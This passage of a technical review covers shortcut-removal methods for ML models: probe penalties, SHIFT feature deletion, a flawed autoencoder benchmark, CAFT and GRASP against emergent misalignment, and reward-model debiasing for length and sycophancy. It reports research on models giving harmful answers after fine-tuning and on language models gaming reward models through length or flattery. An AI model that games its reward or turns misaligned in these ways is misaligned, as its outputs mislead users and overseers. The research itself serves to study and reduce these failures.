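The shortcut ratio is the share of training examples that contain the cue. At every tenth of training, Singh fitted two linear probes to each layer, one for the task label and one for the shortcut, and compared their weight vectors:

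|cos(w_task, w_shortcut)| = |w_task · w_shortcut| / (‖w_task‖ ‖w_shortcut‖)

The value is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line.

The capital-letter shortcut reduced accuracy the most. Llama classified 93.2% of clean sentences correctly when trained without the shortcut, but only 49.0%, no better than guessing, when 99% of its training examples contained it. Gemma's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. These models had only 2,000 training examples, so about 20 lacked the shortcut. With 10,000 examples and the same ratio, Llama scored 69.6%, which suggests that the number of examples without the shortcut mattered as well as their share.

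Singh adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the correlation between the last layer's projections onto the two probes' directions. During training, Singh refits the probes every ten steps on a balanced set of examples. The table gives accuracy at a ratio of 99%, measured on text without the cue or, for word overlap, on balanced text.

| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With penalty | Just Train Twice |
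|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

Just Train Twice relies on the mistakes of a first model, but that model made few. For Llama and capitals, it got only 7 of the 10,000 training examples wrong.

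The gains from the penalty need replication. All four are exactly 10.0 points, and both changes for the speaker prefix are exactly −0.2, which is surprising for separately trained models. The main results also come from a single random seed. An appendix presents three more, but one plot's legend labels those curves "illustrative seed variants", so it is unclear whether they are measurements.

The penalty requires a balanced set of examples with labels for both the task and the shortcut. Anyone with such a set could also retrain the last layer on it, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with images. Singh doesn't report how the penalty compares with that method.

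### Does the angle describe the model or the probe data?

Correlated labels can bring two probes' directions closer together even if the model represents the features separately. Kumar and colleagues object to erasure methods on similar grounds, because a probe for the shortcut also uses the core feature. Singh avoided the training set's 99% correlation by fitting the probes on separate, balanced data.

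The "balanced" probe set for sentiment may still correlate the cue with the label. It has 100 examples with a "50/50 shortcut mix", which could mean that half of the examples contain the cue and that the cue follows the same rule as in training. In that case, if clean text is in lower case, capitals appear only in negative sentences, and a quarter of all examples are in capitals. The correlation between capitals and negative sentiment is then 0.58, so a sentiment probe would learn to use capitals whether or not the fine-tuned classifier uses them.

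The same interpretation could explain why the angle indicated little overlap for the speaker prefix. If the shortcut probe detects whether a sentence has a prefix, its labels are independent of sentiment, because positive and negative sentences have prefixes equally often.

The published curves don't show how much of the cosine comes from the probe data. They track the cosine during training only at a ratio of 99%. For capitals, Llama's average cosine over the deep layers stayed between roughly 0.25 and 0.28 from the first measurement to the last, so most of training hardly changed it. To measure the probe data's contribution, one could fit the same probes to the model before fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning without a shortcut.

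The cosine also did not predict when the penalty would help. In Llama, it was about 0.09 to 0.15 for the speaker prefix and 0.10 to 0.15 for word overlap. With 10,000 training examples, the two shortcuts were about equally harmful, lowering Llama's accuracy by 14 and 15 points when the cue stopped working, but the penalty appeared to help only with word overlap. In those larger runs, the cosine for the speaker prefix was below 0.01, so its value depends heavily on the set-up.

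Some of these values are close to what chance would produce. The weight vector of a regularised probe fitted on 100 examples is a combination of their 100 representations, and two random directions in a 100-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of 0.08. The cosine may still reflect something about the model, but this experiment can't separate that from the effects of the probe data.

### Deleting features that a person can interpret

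A *sparse autoencoder* represents a network's internal activity as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Training penalises the weights so that most are zero for any one input. Many of the features then respond to something a person can recognise, such as language associated with women.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove gender from a classifier of professions. Their training set contained biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, has five steps:

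1. Train a linear classifier on the representations of a language model, in this case Pythia-70M, which is very small.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
3. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature most, look at the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
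4. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

The effect in step 2 is the change in loss when one feature becomes zero:

effect = loss(x, feature set to 0) − loss(x)

Running the network again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximated each feature's effect from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.

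The test set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier's output should match the person's gender 50% of the time. The gender column in the table shows how often it does. Concept bottleneck probing gives the classifier only the similarities between a biography's representation and each concept in a list.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
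| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although no training example contradicted the shortcut. A person who knew the intended task supplied the missing information by choosing which features to delete. This worked at least as well as using gender labels to choose the same number of features. Deleting neurons instead worked much worse, and almost none of the neurons were interpretable enough for a person to judge.

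Retraining the classifier after SHIFT did not restore its reliance on gender, whereas Belrose and colleagues found that refitting a profession classifier after LEACE restored much of the bias. The results may differ because SHIFT deletes features at many places in the network, while a single edit to a final representation can leave traces of gender that a new classifier learns to use.

The shortcut doesn't have to be named in advance, but someone has to recognise it among the features. In this experiment, the researchers had chosen gender as the shortcut and knew what to look for, so the result doesn't show how often a person would notice an unexpected one. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1–15% of the variance in the network's activity, and nobody can inspect a shortcut in that part.

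Later work on the same biographies obtained similar or better scores. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for a particular subject and raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy (without retraining) from 76.0% to 88.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) matched SHIFT's profession accuracy using fewer features and a faster way to select them. Both results suggest that better tools improve the method, but neither shows how well it works on other shortcuts.

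### A benchmark that can reward worse autoencoders

Human inspection is slow, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model and also tried skipping the inspection. Scores with and without inspection had a correlation of 0.81. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the procedure in a set of tests for comparing autoencoders and applied the tests to more than 200 of them.

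The benchmark trains a biased classifier, deletes the features most associated with the shortcut, and measures how much accuracy on the intended task improves. Unlike SHIFT, it needs labels for the shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several of the suite's tasks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found serious problems with this score. With 500 features deleted, the score fell as the autoencoders trained, which would mean that untrained autoencoders are better than trained ones. With ten features deleted, it still fell for two of four autoencoders. Chanin also tested the score on artificial data with known features, where it was negatively correlated with an autoencoder's true quality when many features were deleted.

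The score is also noisy. For one autoencoder, it averaged 0.174 with ten features deleted, and one run each can reliably distinguish two autoencoders only if their scores differ by at least 0.031. Chanin advises against using the score to evaluate autoencoders.

A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has isolated a shortcut in a few features, because deleting hundreds of features may remove the shortcut even when it is spread across all of them. This doesn't imply that SHIFT failed to remove gender in the original experiment, since Marks and colleagues measured that directly.

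### Projecting out a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can introduce a shortcut that the original model didn't use. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a spurious correlation. The instructions used to generate the code asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example combines the coding task with a malicious persona. Models fine-tuned on the same kind of code with an educational purpose did not give the harmful answers.

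*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, or CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a model from learning the unwanted part. It first finds directions that represent the unwanted concept, using either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, it removes them from the internal representation h by the same orthogonal projection as in concept erasure, with the directions as the columns of V:

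h̃ = (I − VVᵀ)h

The projection also removes these directions from the gradient on the backward pass, so earlier layers are not trained to add more of the concept to the representation.

Later layers can't learn a new response to it either. Suppose a layer multiplies h̃ by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient at the layer's output. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by ΔW = −η g h̃ᵀ. For any removed direction v,

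ΔW v = −η g (h̃·v) = 0

so fine-tuning leaves the layer's response to v as it was. This is only approximate in real language models, which rescale the representation between layers and use more complicated optimisers. It also applies only to the chosen directions, so the model could still learn the concept through others.

The next table gives results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. It reports misaligned answers as a share of the coherent answers to general questions. The task score is the share of new coding prompts that the model completed with vulnerable code, as it was fine-tuned to do. The original model completed 39.9% of these prompts with vulnerable code.

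| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction removed from gradients, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction removed from gradients, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With principal components, CAFT cut misaligned answers to an eighth but lost nine points on the task. With a sparse autoencoder, it removed fewer than half of the misaligned answers. The two rows for labelled directions show that a second pass through the data improved the task score, but most of the misalignment came back. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model learning new directions for the same persona.

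### Finding the unwanted direction without labels

CAFT needs labels for the unwanted concept, so someone must know what to look for. GRASP, the method that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose, does not. It fine-tunes the model normally once, using a small trainable addition ΔW to each weight matrix. It then takes the strongest component of each addition, given by its top singular vectors u and v, discards the fine-tuned model and starts again. In the second run, it removes that component from every gradient matrix G:

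G ← G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

The original model can still use whatever it already stored along these directions, but fine-tuning can't strengthen that use.

The method relies on three assumptions. The shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, the task pushes them in many different directions, and the average push from the shortcut is much larger. Ignoring noise, the alignment between the recovered component and the true shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then at least

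1 − 2T / (S√r)

where S and T are the sizes of the average gradients for the shortcut and the task, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the shortcut's gradient is five times as large and the task spreads evenly over 16 directions, the alignment is at least 0.9.

If the assumptions fail, the bound becomes meaningless. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the theory doesn't imply that the method will find a shortcut where none dominates. But the algorithm would still remove the strongest component, which might then belong to the task. The researchers suggest inspecting the component first, which reintroduces human judgement. The features for a simple task, such as telling positive from negative sentences, might well concentrate in a single direction, so the algorithm could remove them.

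They also tested GRASP on a more natural correlation. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on financial advice from Reddit, where 70% of the documents leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. Then they asked it about unrelated political topics, such as healthcare and gun control. For comparison, they applied CAFT's projection with GRASP's directions. The last column is another language model's rating of the financial advice, from 0 to 5.

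| Method | Probability of right-leaning answer | Financial content |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| CAFT's projection with GRASP's directions | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP removed more than half of the political drift, while CAFT's projection removed about a tenth. But every fine-tuned model gave less substantial advice than the original. By this measure, fine-tuning brought no benefit, so the test provides little evidence about whether GRASP protects a useful skill.

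CAFT's projection did better when the training data consisted of subtly bad medical advice. It cut the rate of misaligned answers to other questions from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GRASP cut it to 0.5%. Applying the projection only after fine-tuning, each time the model answered, gave a rate of 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of 800 questions and followed its medical training much less closely. These comparisons used directions that CAFT's inventors didn't choose, so they may understate how well it works with labelled directions.

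*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared CAFT with other methods in nine set-ups and five families of models. The training data in each set-up taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, together with an unwanted one, such as emergent misalignment. On average, CAFT was worse than the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, results varied a lot between set-ups, and the best methods included the paper's own. This is still the broadest of these tests of CAFT, and it provides no evidence that projecting out a concept is generally better than the alternatives.

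### Reward models that prefer long answers

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers during training. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, in which people preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, by minimising

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns the difference into a probability. A language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. People often prefer longer answers, so the reward model can use length as a shortcut, and the language model can then raise its score by writing more without writing anything better.

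Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, applied the idea of separate heads to this problem. ODIN's final layer computes two scores from the same representation, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. During training, their sum has to predict which answer people preferred:

L_rank = −log σ( r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w) − r_Q(x, y_l) − r_L(x, y_l) )

Two further terms push the scores apart. In the first, ρ is the ordinary correlation within a batch:

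L_length = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

L_orth = |W_Q W_Lᵀ|

The length term rewards r_L for following the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and penalises r_Q for doing so. The other term pushes the weight vectors of the two heads, W_Q and W_L, towards right angles. Both terms could reach low values if W_Q shrank to zero, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. The full loss is

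L_rank + λ_L [L_length(y_w) + L_length(y_l)] + λ_O L_orth

with both λs set to 1. After training the reward model, they discard the length head and use only r_Q.

The table compares ODIN with an ordinary reward model. Both started from Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and were trained on about 22,000 comparisons. The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which is 0 when longer answers score higher as often as they score lower.

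| Measure | Ordinary | ODIN without L_orth | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of score with length | 0.42 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by about one point. But when people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still scored it higher less than half the time. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

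A likely reason is that L_length measures the correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts, whereas the reward model is used to compare answers to the same prompt. The quality head may also rely on properties that tend to increase with length, such as the amount of detail, some of which make an answer better.

ODIN nevertheless improved the language models trained with it. Chen and colleagues trained models with two reinforcement learning algorithms and had GPT-4 compare their answers with Vicuna's. At any given average answer length of 210 tokens or more, models trained with ODIN scored higher than models trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary reward model was combined with an explicit length penalty and more tuning. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred those from models trained with ODIN.

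Someone has to identify length as the shortcut, but a program can measure it by counting tokens, so no one has to label answers by hand. Using the same loss against flattery would require a flattery score for every answer.

### Style, agreement and new biases

Later methods have extended the idea to other biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses orthogonal projection on trained reward models, under the name *mechanistic reward shaping*. If the score is a weighted sum w·h of the final representation h, and v is a unit vector for the bias, the projection changes the score to

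w·h − (v·h)(w·v)

It therefore subtracts the bias reading v·h times the reward model's weight on the direction v. Someone must name the bias to find v.

Removing one direction works better for some biases than others, because it can't do much about a bias that no single direction captures. For length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, a linear probe reached an AUROC of up to 100%. For style, the AUROC ranged from 66% to 85% across reward models. For distinguishing agreement that leads to a wrong answer from agreement that leads to a right one, it ranged from 49% to 77%, and the low end is no better than chance.

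Two other methods target agreement with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) learns a disentangled representation and tests it on questions with the user's opinion added, where the right answer usually agrees with the user. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, slightly less often than one that assigned random scores. The disentangled version performed more like a model trained on unbiased data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) inserts a flattering phrase into part of a preference dataset and reports that its method was less affected by the phrase than two alternatives were.

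Both experiments used cues the researchers had planted. A fixed phrase or a stated opinion is probably easier to isolate than flattery in ordinary conversation, which can take many forms.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) separately tests mechanistic reward shaping on five reward models. The correlation between score and length moved towards zero in all five. Answer quality, measured by a win rate that corrects for length, improved for four. The fifth had a win rate of 46.2%, where 50% would mean no difference, so reducing length bias doesn't guarantee better answers.

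*Reward Bias Substitution* is named after a further risk, that a language model which can no longer gain reward from one bias will exploit another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found the same problem with two shortcuts in pictures of cars. The test of mechanistic reward shaping didn't measure whether this happened, but *Reward Bias Substitution* also contains data that make it plausible. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses with one label for sycophancy were 73 to 129 characters shorter than the rest, depending on the statistical model, while a second label had no consistent relation to length. A reward model that stops favouring long answers could therefore start to favour one kind of sycophancy.
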